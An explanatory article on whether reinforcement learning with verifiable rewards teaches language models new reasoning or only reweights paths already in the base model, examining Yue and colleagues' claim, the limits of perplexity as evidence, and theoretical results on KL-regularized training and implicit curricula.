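# Do the reasoning paths of RL-trained language models already lie in the base model's distribution? Perplexity and other tests

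## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and the claim about base models

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own answers. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks each one, and training makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. The method suits problems whose answers a program can check easily, such as mathematics questions with a known final answer or programming tasks with unit tests. It is a large part of how OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, the first widely known "reasoning models", became good at mathematics and code.

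Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model new ways of reasoning or increases how often it uses reasoning it could already produce, but rarely did. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current RLVR does the latter, and much of the later work is a reply to them. They compared the base model, which is the model before RLVR, with the RL model that training produced. A base model has usually had only pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus.

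### How a language model assigns probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a problem $x$ and the tokens written so far, it computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

The sampling program draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response $y$ of $n$ tokens is therefore a product:

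$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

An exponential is never zero, so the model gives some probability to every string of tokens, including nonsense and proofs that nobody has found. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks fast as the response gets longer. If each token in a 1,000-token response has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about $10^{-46}$. The model would almost certainly never produce that exact response twice, even though each token was likely.

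People often change these probabilities before sampling. Temperature is a number $T$ that divides every score before the softmax, and a value below 1 widens the gaps between scores. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.6 changes them to about 0.91 and 0.09. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, sets the others to zero and rescales what remains. Yue and colleagues sampled both base and RL models at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, with up to 16,384 tokens per response for most models and no worked examples in the prompt. A model's "sampling distribution" therefore depends on the prompt and the decoding settings, and with top-p truncation it does contain zeros.

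### One step of training

To compare algorithms, Yue and colleagues did their own training runs, in which each step used 128 problems and the model wrote 8 responses to each at temperature 1.0. In RLVR of this kind, the checker gives a response a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if not. It ignores the reasoning path, the written steps before the answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a correct answer reached by sound reasoning.

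The next part of the step depends on the algorithm. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, compares the responses to one problem with each other. Response $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose 2 of the 8 responses are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update adjusts the model's weights to make every token of a correct response more probable in its context and every token of a wrong response less probable. If all 8 responses are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem in that step.

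GRPO also limits how far one batch of samples can move the model. Once a token's probability has risen by a factor of $1+\epsilon$ since the sampling, a further rise doesn't increase the training objective. With the common setting $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token at 0.5 can rise to about 0.6, but a token at 0.01 only to about 0.012. DAPO, an algorithm that ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in 2025, loosens the limit on increases (to 0.28 in its published settings) and keeps the limit on decreases, so unlikely tokens can rise faster. A token that rose by the full allowance with each batch would need about 22 batches to get from 0.01 to 0.5 under the tighter limit and about 16 under DAPO's. DAPO also discards groups in which all the responses are right or all are wrong, and samples other problems in their place.

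The mechanics of the training suggest why the base model might set a ceiling. Let $s(x)$ be the probability that a single sampled response to problem $x$ passes the check. If $s(x)$ is 1 in 1,000, a group of 8 responses contains a correct answer about once in 125 tries, so the training occasionally has something to reinforce. If $s(x)$ is 1 in a billion, it almost never does. This does not establish a ceiling, because all problems share the same weights. An update on an easier problem also shifts the probabilities on a harder one, so $s(x)$ for the harder problem can rise before the model has ever solved it.

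### What Yue and colleagues claimed

Yue and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, first posted their paper in April 2025, and it was a runner-up for the best paper award at the NeurIPS conference that year. They mainly claim that the reasoning paths of RL models are "already included in the base models' sampling distribution", and that RL models' abilities are therefore "bounded" by the base model. They inferred this from repeated sampling, in which base models overtook RL models once both had enough attempts at each problem, and from a base model's low perplexity (a per-token measure of surprise) on an RL model's answers.

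"Base model" means different things in their experiments. For mathematics they used purely pretrained models, mainly Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and compared each with a version trained directly with RLVR. For code and for problems with images, RLVR on a raw pretrained model tends to be unstable and to bring little improvement, so they used existing open-source RLVR models with other starting points. DeepCoder-14B, for instance, started from a distilled model, which had learned to imitate the written reasoning of the stronger DeepSeek-R1. Even if all of DeepCoder's reasoning was already present in its starting model, it may have come from distillation rather than pretraining.

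Yue and colleagues have softened their claim. An early version of their abstract said that current training "does not elicit fundamentally new reasoning patterns". Yang Yue, who led the study, was as categorical in a remark that the news site The Decoder quoted: "it doesn't enable the model to solve problems that the base model can't solve". The November 2025 revision of the abstract replaces "does not" with "rarely". A single clear counterexample is therefore no longer enough to refute the claim, which now depends on how often training elicits such patterns.

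The revision left the sentence about reasoning paths unchanged, and it fits poorly with the word "rarely". If all the paths were in the base model's distribution in any interesting sense, there would be no exceptions. The slides for the NeurIPS talk mix the two claims in the same way. Yue and colleagues wrote there that current RLVR gains "rarely expand reasoning boundary" and that very few problems are solvable only by the RL model, but in the summary they wrote that the RL model "is bounded by its base model". They also limited the conclusion to current RLVR in the open-source community, although a preliminary test had included Magistral Medium, a near-frontier model from the French company Mistral. The claim is best read as describing a strong tendency in the models of 2025, not a law about reinforcement learning.

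### Three meanings of "already in the distribution"

The same long response is almost never sampled twice, so when we ask how much probability a path needs to count as present, we have to consider all the responses that follow a given line of reasoning, in whatever words. Let $P$ be the total probability that the base model gives to those responses.

The weakest criterion counts a path as in the base model's distribution if its $P$ is above zero. The path then lies in the model's nominal support, the set of all responses with nonzero probability. Without truncation, every path meets this criterion, even for a network with random weights. Yue and colleagues meant more than this. They pointed out that even uniform draws from the vocabulary would produce the correct reasoning given an astronomical number of samples, and they stressed that their base models found it with 128 or 1,024.

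Their remark suggests a stricter standard, that the path be reachable, meaning that someone who samples the base model a practical number of times would probably see it. In $k$ independent attempts, the chance of at least one such response is $1-(1-P)^k$, which is about 63% when $P = 1/k$. With 1,024 attempts, $P$ must be about one in a thousand. *The Invisible Leash?* (2025) uses a related notion, "empirical support", which covers only responses whose probability is not negligible. Any such threshold depends on the number of samples, since a path that is unreachable with 1,000 samples may be reachable with a million.

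The strictest standard is that the path is likely on an ordinary attempt, with $P$ at a tenth, say, or a half.

One problem is enough to pull these apart. Take the sum of the squares of the binomial coefficients $\binom{10}{0}, \binom{10}{1}, \dots, \binom{10}{10}$, which is 184,756. A model can work out the eleven squares and add them. It can also notice that the sum counts the ways to pick a committee of 10 from ten men and ten women, which is $\binom{20}{10}$. Say that the committee argument takes four turns: look for something to count instead of calculating, replace one factor $\binom{10}{k}$ by $\binom{10}{10-k}$, bring in a second group of ten, and count the committee as a whole. Suppose that at each turn the base model gives 0.01 to the token that opens the right move and 0.99 to a token that carries on with the arithmetic, and that the rest of the argument then follows without trouble.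 (These figures are invented for illustration. The identity is a textbook one, and a real model may well know it.)

| Decoding settings | Chance of the committee argument in one attempt | Chance of at least one in 1,024 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature 1, no truncation | $10^{-8}$ | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Temperature 0.6, no truncation | about $5 \times 10^{-14}$ | about $5 \times 10^{-11}$ |
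| Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

At temperature 1, the committee argument is in the nominal support, but it is neither reachable nor likely. Top-p truncation removes it from the support as well. If the argument had only one difficult turn, $P$ at temperature 1 would be 0.01. The path would then be reachable, because 1,024 attempts would almost certainly produce it at least once, but it would not be likely, because a single attempt would miss it 99% of the time.

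The same base model might get 184,756 in a third of its attempts by adding squares. Anyone who counts solved problems would correctly put this one within the base model's reach, but would learn nothing about the committee argument. This matters for Yue and colleagues because most of their evidence is about which problems a model can solve, while their conclusion is about reasoning paths. They did read some of the base models' reasoning on hard problems, and found at least one correct path for most of those problems. That helps rule out lucky guesses, but it doesn't establish that the base model's path was the one the RL model uses.

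They also move between standards. Their sampling results concern which reasoning paths the base model can reach, but they concluded from the perplexity results that RL models' responses are "highly likely to be generated by the base model", which is the strictest standard. This cannot be true of all correct reasoning. In one of their training runs, the average single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%. RLVR can only produce a gain like that on problems where the base model usually failed, meaning that its correct paths, taken together, were not likely. That leaves reachability as the only version of the claim that is neither trivial nor plainly false.

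### What depends on the answer

A practical question is whether testing a base model can predict what it will be able to solve after reinforcement learning. If RLVR only makes reachable paths more frequent, an evaluator with a checker can sample the base model a thousand times on each problem and get, before any RL training, a good list of the problems the RL model could learn to solve. If RLVR can also make a path with probability $10^{-8}$ common, that list will be incomplete, and the evaluator will underestimate the trained model.

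The other question is whether reinforcement learning can take a language model beyond its pretraining at all. In their talk, Yue and colleagues asked whether language models had reached their "AlphaGo moment". The phrase refers to the Go program's 37th move in a 2016 game against Lee Sedol, a strategy it had discovered on its own. They answered that open-source RLVR may not have reached that point yet, because the number of possible texts is vast, exploration only samples one token after another, and rewards are rare. If they are right, further gains need better pretraining, new ways of exploring, or distillation from a stronger model. In their experiments, distillation did extend the range of problems a model could solve. However, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, an ICLR 2026 paper, reports that current RLVR can extend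 the reasoning boundary in mathematics and code.

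## What perplexity measures and what it leaves out

Yue and colleagues took a base model's low perplexity on RL responses as evidence that it would probably have generated them itself. For a response $y$ of $n$ tokens to a problem $x$, the perplexity under model $m$ is

$$\text{PPL}_m(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p_m(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

The term $-\ln p$ is the surprise of one token. It is zero for a token with probability 1, 0.69 for a token with probability 0.5, and 13.8 for a token with probability one in a million. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average surprise over all the tokens. A model can score a response it didn't write, and base perplexity is the perplexity of any response when the base model scores it.

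Suppose the problem is "What is 17 × 23?" and the response is "17 × 23 = 391", followed by the end token. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Token | Probability | Surprise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| × | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 23 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| = | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 391 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| end of response | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The total surprise is 2.47, the average is 0.41, and the perplexity is $e^{0.41}$, or about 1.51. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing each token from 1.51 equally likely options. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which occurs when the model gives every token in the text a probability of 1. More than half of the surprise comes from "391", the only token that required multiplication. The "23" adds almost no surprise because it is copied from the question.

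Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.085, the chance that the model writes exactly this response. Perplexity and probability are tied together by the length:

$$P(y \mid x) = \text{PPL}^{-n}$$

Yue and colleagues wrote that lower perplexity indicates that "the model has a higher likelihood of generating this response". This follows from the equation when two responses have the same length, but not when their lengths differ. In either case, perplexity is calculated for one exact string of tokens.

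### One response and all its rewordings

A 1,000-token response with a perplexity of 1.2 looks well predicted, since its tokens have a geometric mean probability of 0.83. But the probability of the whole response is $1.2^{-1000}$, or about $10^{-79}$, so nobody will ever sample that exact response. If "likely to be generated" referred to exact strings, nearly everything the base model writes at that length would also count as unlikely.

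The number of different responses makes up for their tiny probabilities. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure this with a "branching factor". They average the entropy of the next token, which is the model's expected surprise when it draws that token from its own probabilities, over the length of the output and raise $e$ to the result. A branching factor of $B$ over $N$ tokens corresponds to about $B^N$ equally likely responses. With $B = 1.2$ and $N = 1000$, the model is in effect drawing from about $10^{79}$ responses, each with a probability of around $10^{-79}$.

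A useful question therefore has to be about a class of responses. *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Tan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the probability of a final answer from that of a single reasoning path. The answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that end in it, so it can be large even when each path's probability is negligible. For the dispute about RLVR, the relevant sum is $P$, which is narrower because it covers only the responses that follow one line of reasoning.

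The perplexity of one member is a poor guide to that sum. Two lines of reasoning could both consist entirely of 1,000-token responses with a perplexity of about 1.2, so scoring one response from each would not distinguish them. If one can be worded in $10^{78}$ ways, its $P$ under the base model is about 0.1, and it will turn up in about one attempt in ten. If the other can be worded in $10^{71}$ ways, its $P$ is about $10^{-8}$, and 1,024 attempts will almost certainly miss it.

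Adding up the probabilities of sampled responses doesn't help either when the responses are long. A thousand different responses, each with probability $10^{-79}$, sum to $10^{-76}$, whatever $P$ is. Zhou and colleagues, who use such sums to choose between answers, note that their method's advantage fades when the probabilities are very small. Counting how often a line of reasoning appears among the samples gives a much better estimate, but it doesn't use perplexity.

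### Longer responses can score lower and be less probable

A long response can have a lower perplexity than a short one and still be far less probable. For example, a 1,600-token response with a perplexity of 1.15 is much more predictable per token than a 400-token response with a perplexity of 1.50. But the long response has a probability of $1.15^{-1600}$, about $10^{-97}$, and the short one has a probability of $1.50^{-400}$, about $10^{-70}$, so the long response is about $10^{27}$ times less probable.

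That comparison isn't entirely fair to the long response. A long text can be worded in more ways, so all the wordings of the long response together may be as probable as all the wordings of the short one. Perplexity doesn't measure this combined probability either. Dividing by length removes the automatic penalty on long texts but introduces a different distortion, because adding predictable words lowers the perplexity.

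In an online discussion of Yue and colleagues' paper, a commenter objected that low base perplexity might only mean that the RL model's responses carry less information per token, for instance because the RL model uses more words to say the same thing. The commenter gave the example of a model that repeats parts of the question. The base model would give the repeated words high probability, which would lower the perplexity even if the tokens that express the reasoning had very low probability.

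For example, suppose the 400-token response with a perplexity of 1.50 is preceded by a 100-token restatement of the question with a perplexity of 1.01. If the restatement doesn't change the probabilities of the response's tokens, the perplexity of the whole text falls to 1.39. The reasoning is the same, but the full text is 2.7 times less probable than the response alone.

Reasoning models often restate the question at the start of a response. Hao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes as Anchors*, trained a small classifier to detect these restatements and found them in 71–86% of responses from three open-source reasoning models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They also had one of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, score the rest of its own responses with and without the opening. Including the opening lowered the perplexity of the rest by a factor of about 3.1 in responses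 with a correct final answer and about 3.6 in those with a wrong one.

If restating a question makes the following steps that much more predictable, a response with the restatement can be more probable than the same response without it, and the arithmetic above is too simple. The measurement isn't enough to establish this, because a response with its opening cut off starts in the middle of a thought, which would make the remaining text less predictable whether or not the missing part was a restatement. The scoring model had also written the text, so we can't tell from the result how a base model would score it. The result does suggest that restatements can lower perplexity both through their own predictable tokens and by making later tokens more predictable, and that the lower score is not a sign of correct reasoning.

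Length may affect perplexity even without padding. Yang and colleagues sampled from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on tasks that included multiple-choice questions, news writing and stories, and found that the branching factor usually fell over the course of an output. Later tokens have more text before them to narrow down what can follow. A long response has a larger share of such tokens, so its average surprise tends to be lower for that reason alone. Yang and colleagues measured models on their own output, and a base model scoring an RL model's text might behave differently, but a comparison between short and long responses still needs some correction for position.

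### A decisive token almost disappears in the average

Suppose a 1,000-token response has a perplexity of 1.200, and the model gave one of its tokens a probability close to 1. Now suppose we replace that token with one whose probability is one in a million, and the other probabilities stay the same. The total negative log-probability rises by 13.8 nats and the average by 0.0138, so the perplexity rises from 1.200 to 1.217. But if the argument depends on the step that this token begins, and no other wording of that step is more probable, the model is now about a million times less likely to produce the argument.

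The same replacement raises perplexity less in a longer response. It would raise the perplexity from 1.200 to 1.378 in a 100-token response, but only to 1.202 in a 10,000-token response.

A rise of 0.017 in perplexity is well within the variation that random sampling produces. For example, if a model always chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05, its 1,000-token responses have an average perplexity of about 1.22. Roughly a third of them fall outside the range from 1.195 to 1.245 because the number of unlikely tokens varies by chance.

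The committee argument for the sum of squared binomial coefficients depended on four tokens with a probability of 0.01 each, so 1,024 attempts would be very unlikely to produce it. In a 1,000-token response that otherwise scored 1.200, those four tokens would raise the perplexity only to 1.222. Averaging hides the type of novelty that matters most here, a few improbable steps separated by routine algebra. A statistic computed separately for the most surprising tokens would be more likely to detect it.

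*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about this weakness. The paper examines the use of perplexity to choose between models. In its task, a model reads a string of bits and a stop symbol, then has to copy the bits. Only one output is correct, so a correct answer can't be reworded.

Suppose that a model correctly copies every opening stretch of some infinite string $\alpha$, and that it gives each correct bit a probability of at least $1-\gamma$, with $\gamma$ below one half. Then, for any $\epsilon > 0$ and every sufficiently large length $N$, there is a string $\beta_N$ that the model fails to copy even though

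$$\ln \text{PPL}(\beta_N) < -\ln(1-\gamma) + \epsilon$$

If the model copies $\alpha$ with complete certainty ($\gamma = 0$), its perplexity on the correct copies of these strings tends to 1, the best possible score, even though it does not write those copies.

The proof flips a single bit of $\alpha$. An earlier theorem by Pasten and colleagues shows that, for Transformers with the usual kinds of position embedding (the part of the network that encodes where each token stands), changing a small enough fraction of the input hardly changes the next-token probabilities, provided the last symbol stays the same. One bit of a very long string is a small enough fraction, so the model's predictions are almost the same as for $\alpha$, and it gets the flipped bit wrong. The model gives the correct bit a low probability, but the proof also assumes that numerical safeguards keep every probability above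 some floor. The surprise of that bit therefore has a maximum, and dividing it by $N$ gives a value that approaches zero as $N$ grows.

The theorem assumes greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable token. Veličković and colleagues extend the argument to random sampling. If the model is confident enough that errors are rare over the whole sequence, it will most likely write $\alpha$ when it should write $\beta$.

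They tested the effect with a string of zeros as $\alpha$ and the same string with a final 1 as $\beta$. They trained a small Transformer only to copy, on strings of up to 16 bits, and prompted Gemma 3 4B, a general language model from Google with 4 billion parameters, to do the same task. As the strings got longer, both models kept a high probability of continuing the zeros, but their probability of copying the final 1 collapsed. The perplexities of the two strings nevertheless moved closer together. The Gemma results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes tried to end the line or its turn too early, but they showed the same trend.

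Suppose a model is copying a string of 1,000 bits. It assigns a probability of 0.9999 to each correct bit except the last, to which it assigns one in a million. The correct copy then has a perplexity of only 1.014, but the model would produce it about once in 1.1 million attempts.

The theorem shows that a perplexity close to 1 does not, in general, imply that the model would produce the text. It doesn't estimate how many RL responses contain a decisive token of this kind, and a mathematical argument, unlike a copy, can usually be worded in several ways that avoid a difficult word.

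In another experiment, Veličković and colleagues tested whether perplexity tracks how often a model is right. They trained a Transformer to say whether a string contains an odd number of ones, again on strings of up to 16 bits, and saved a copy every 100 training steps. On new strings of familiar lengths, copies with lower perplexity were more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94 between log-perplexity and an accuracy score. On 128-bit strings the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest perplexities, because it was very confident and confident mistakes raise perplexity sharply. So even the perplexity of correct answers can be a poor guide to a model's success rate, at least on problems unlike those in its training.

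### Typical responses do not have the lowest perplexity

The most probable outcome of a random process can look nothing like its usual outcomes. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads with a probability of 0.6. Over 100 flips, the most probable single sequence is all heads, but its probability is only $6.5 \times 10^{-23}$. A particular sequence with 60 heads is 11 million times less probable, but there are about $1.4 \times 10^{28}$ such sequences, so people usually see results with roughly 60 heads. If we treat the flips as tokens, all heads has a perplexity of 1.67 and each sequence with 60 heads has a perplexity of 1.96. The sequence with the lower perplexity is therefore the one that almost never occurs.

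Information theorists use the term "typical set" for what *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) informally describes as all the samples we would expect to get. For very long texts, this set holds nearly all of the probability. The classical theory assumes a process with stable statistics, which language models don't have. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai proved a version without that assumption in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024). They showed that when a model writes a long text, the logarithm of the text's perplexity is almost always close to the average entropy of the token distributions at each step. Each text therefore has a perplexity we would expect if the model had written it, and its actual perplexity can be higher or lower.

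Mudireddy and colleagues checked this on GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. The models' own texts stayed within two standard deviations of the predicted value. For Llama, a magazine article and a text by OpenAI's o1 Pro had perplexities several standard deviations too high, while passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* had perplexities that were too low. Llama had evidently memorized these passages, and for the *Alice* passage it gave the actual next token a probability of about 99% on average. Even so, we would expect a randomly sampled continuation to depart from the book after about 100 tokens. The low perplexity therefore shows that the passage was in Llama's training data, but not that Llama would normally write the exact passage at length.

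Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step, is the equivalent of all heads. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial texts at every step and usually finds even more probable text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues used GPT-2 to continue passages from the web, then to score both its own continuations and the human ones. The human continuations had a perplexity of 12.38 and the beam-search ones 1.48. Many of the beam-search texts were useless loops, including one that repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. They found that each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable, so a loop's perplexity falls as it gets longer. *Mirostat* (2020) reports a nearly linear relation between the logarithm of perplexity and the amount of repetition.

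Newer models also loop. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports loops in every reasoning model it tested, although the larger models in each family looped less. If a response consists of 1,000 tokens at a perplexity of 1.20 followed by a 1,000-token loop at 1.001, its overall perplexity is 1.10, so the loop lowers the response's perplexity under the base model without adding any reasoning.

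Yue and colleagues described responses at the lower end of the base model's own perplexity range as those it "tends to generate". The base model does produce such responses, but most of its samples lie nearer the middle of the range. An RL response with a lower perplexity under the base model than the average base response is more predictable per token, but it may still be atypical of the base model.

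### What truncation forbids

Decoding settings also affect a response's chance of being sampled, but perplexity normally doesn't reflect them. It is usually calculated from the model's plain token probabilities, without the top-p truncation (nucleus sampling) that Holtzman and colleagues introduced. A response can therefore have a low perplexity but no chance of being sampled if it contains even one token that truncation excludes.

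Truncation can exclude even a token with a probability of 0.14. Suppose there are only two candidates for the next token, and the program applies a temperature of 0.6 and then truncates at a top-p of 0.95, the values that Yue and colleagues used for sampling. The less likely candidate is excluded if its probability before the temperature is applied is below about 0.146. A token with a probability of 0.14 has a surprise of only 1.97. If it replaced a nearly certain token in a 1,000-token response with a perplexity of 1.200, the perplexity would rise to only 1.202, but the chance of sampling that response would fall to zero.

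Scoring with the truncated probabilities would match the sampling, but a single token that truncation gives zero probability makes the perplexity infinite. Mudireddy and colleagues had a similar problem when they scored outside texts using only the 100 most probable tokens at each position. When the actual next token wasn't among the 100, they replaced the least probable one with it.

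## What theory says reinforcement learning does to a base model's distribution

Perplexity doesn't measure how often a base model would reason in a given way. Another approach is to work out what RL training should do to the base model's probabilities and compare real models with that prediction.

Many RL recipes maximize the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. For one problem, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the base model's probability of response $y$, $\pi(y)$ the trained model's probability, and $r(y)$ the reward, which is 1 or 0. The objective is

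$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. To find the best $\pi$, we can treat the probability of every response as a free number, add a multiplier $\lambda$ for the condition that the probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero:

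$$r(y) - \beta\left(\ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = s\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-s)$$

where $s$ is the base model's success probability on the problem. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains this derivation, but the result is older than language models. Physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its use in control theory to papers by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007.

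The optimum multiplies the probability of every correct response by one factor and that of every wrong response by a smaller factor. With $s = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.2$, each correct response becomes 17.7 times more probable, each wrong response falls to 12% of its old probability, and the success probability rises from 0.05 to 0.89.

A response that starts with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero, so this kind of training never adds anything to the nominal support. That sounds like a proof of Yue and colleagues' claim, but it settles little, because without truncation the nominal support already contains every response. (The zeros that top-p truncation creates aren't permanent, because the sampling program recalculates the cut-off from the trained model's own scores.)

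Reweighting can also change the success probability drastically. If a problem has $s = 10^{-8}$, a thousand samples from the base model will almost certainly all fail. The success probability at the optimum is still only about $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$ with $\beta = 0.2$, but it is 83% with $\beta = 0.05$.

The formula assumes that training can set the probabilities for each problem separately and reaches the optimum. Real models share weights across problems and learn from a limited number of samples.

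### If training only filtered

As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the factor for wrong responses goes to zero and the factor for correct ones goes to $1/s$. In the limit, the RL model behaves like the base model with a checker that discards every wrong answer. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, treat this distribution as the ideal result of RLVR because, among all distributions that always answer correctly, it is the closest to the base model in KL divergence.

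Under pure filtering every correct response gains the same amount of log-probability, $\ln(1/s)$. At $s = 0.05$ that is 3.0 nats for the whole response. Spread over $n$ tokens, the gain barely changes perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}_{\text{RL}}(y) = \text{PPL}_{\text{base}}(y) \cdot s^{1/n}$$

A 1,000-token response with a base perplexity of 1.200 would have a perplexity of 1.196 under the RL model. Even at $s = 10^{-8}$, where training turns almost certain failure into certain success, the log-probability gain is only 18.4 nats and the perplexity falls to 1.178.

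The gain is not spread evenly, however. By Bayes' rule, the filtered model's probability for the next token is the base model's probability multiplied by

$$\frac{\text{chance of a correct answer after this token}}{\text{chance of a correct answer before it}}$$

where the base model finishes the response in both cases. A token that raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.4 becomes four times more probable, and a token that makes no difference to the outcome keeps its old probability. Along a correct response these factors multiply to $1/s$. If four improbable turns decide whether a solution works, nearly all of the gain falls on the tokens that open them.

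We can also test for pure filtering with perplexity. Filtering preserves the relative probabilities of correct responses, so the RL model's responses to a problem should have the same distribution of base perplexities as the base model's own correct responses to it. The comparison must leave out the base model's wrong responses, which may have different perplexities, and must be made separately for each problem. Pooling the problems would skew it, because the base model's correct responses come mostly from easy problems, whereas the filtered model answers every problem correctly every time.

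If real RL responses matched this prediction, it would suggest that training hadn't changed how the model solves the problems it gets right. It wouldn't show that the base model could reach those solutions in practice, because the prediction is the same for $s = 0.3$ and $s = 10^{-8}$.

There are good reasons to expect a mismatch. Many recipes set $\beta$ to exactly zero, which is different from letting it approach zero. With no penalty, the objective is the success rate alone. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) notes that the filtered distribution maximizes this objective, but so does any other distribution over correct answers, including one that puts all its probability on a single memorized solution. Which one the model ends up with depends on the training dynamics.

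Kruszewski and colleagues argue that the penalty protects diversity poorly even when it is used. The penalized objective is equivalent to minimizing a KL divergence that penalizes the model heavily for producing responses the target distribution excludes, but only lightly for omitting some that the target includes. A model that matched the target exactly would still keep all the responses the target includes, but real models stop short of that optimum and can lose some kinds of correct answer during training.

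*The Invisible Leash?* proves that neither the KL-penalized optimum nor its filtering limit can lower coverage, measured by pass@k (the share of problems solved at least once in $k$ attempts), because neither lowers $s$ on any problem. In practice, RL-trained models fail on some problems that their base models could solve, so filtering alone cannot explain how RL changes them.

### When no sample is correct

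The optimum depends on the reward of every possible response, but actual training only learns the rewards of the responses it samples. If the model samples $n$ independent responses and $s$ stays constant, the chance that none is correct is

$$(1-s)^n$$

With a group of 8 and $s = 0.05$, there is a 66% chance that every response is wrong, and GRPO then gets no direct signal from the problem. Repeated visits help only if $s$ is not too small. After 100 visits, or 800 responses, a problem with $s = 0.001$ still has a 45% chance of having produced no correct answer. At $s = 10^{-8}$ the chance is 99.999%, so without some other source of signal, training is very unlikely to reach the 83% success that the formula predicts at $\beta = 0.05$.

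Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove a version of this intuition. They study a simple form of policy gradient, the family of algorithms that includes GRPO. When the base model gives the correct response a probability of at least $\alpha$, the number of checked answers needed for training grows roughly as $1/\alpha$. When the base model is hardly better than random guessing, that number can grow exponentially with the length of the response. The exponential growth disappears if a checker grades every token as the model writes it, because the model no longer has to get the whole response right before it learns anything.

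These theorems assume a simplified model in which only the last layer learns, each problem has exactly one correct response, and some setting of that layer would favour every correct token by a fixed margin. In a real problem, the comparable quantity is $s$, which covers every correct wording. The exponential growth is also a worst case, so practice on related problems could still make a particular hard problem easier.

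### Many likely steps, one unlikely path

Suppose a solution needs twenty steps in a row, and the base model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem with probability $0.5^{20}$, or about once in a million attempts, so a thousand attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 0.9, the success probability becomes $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. No single step is new, since the base model could already do each one half the time.

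The long problem itself can't provide the training signal at first, but short ones can. A one-step problem with $s = 0.5$ gives a group of 8 a mix of right and wrong answers 99% of the time. If the long problem uses the same skills, its success probability rises while the model practises on the short ones:

| Accuracy of each step | Success on the 20-step problem | Chance that a group of 8 contains a correct answer |
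| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.0001% | 0.0008% |
| 0.7 | 0.08% | 0.6% |
| 0.8 | 1.2% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 12% | 65% |
| 0.95 | 36% | 97% |

By the time the steps are 90% accurate, the model produces some correct answers to the long problem, and GRPO can train on it directly. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves a version of this for a Transformer on a synthetic multi-step task. If the training problems cover the range of difficulty smoothly, the model progresses from easier problems to slightly harder ones. Large gaps in difficulty make learning stall for long periods and then jump.

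By this argument, an RL model can learn to reach solutions that the base model would almost never sample in full. In the example, the claim that RLVR only makes reachable paths more frequent is false for the whole solution but true for each step. The base model's perplexity would barely reflect the difficulty, since twenty steps with a probability of 0.5 each add only about as much surprise as one token with a probability of one in a million.

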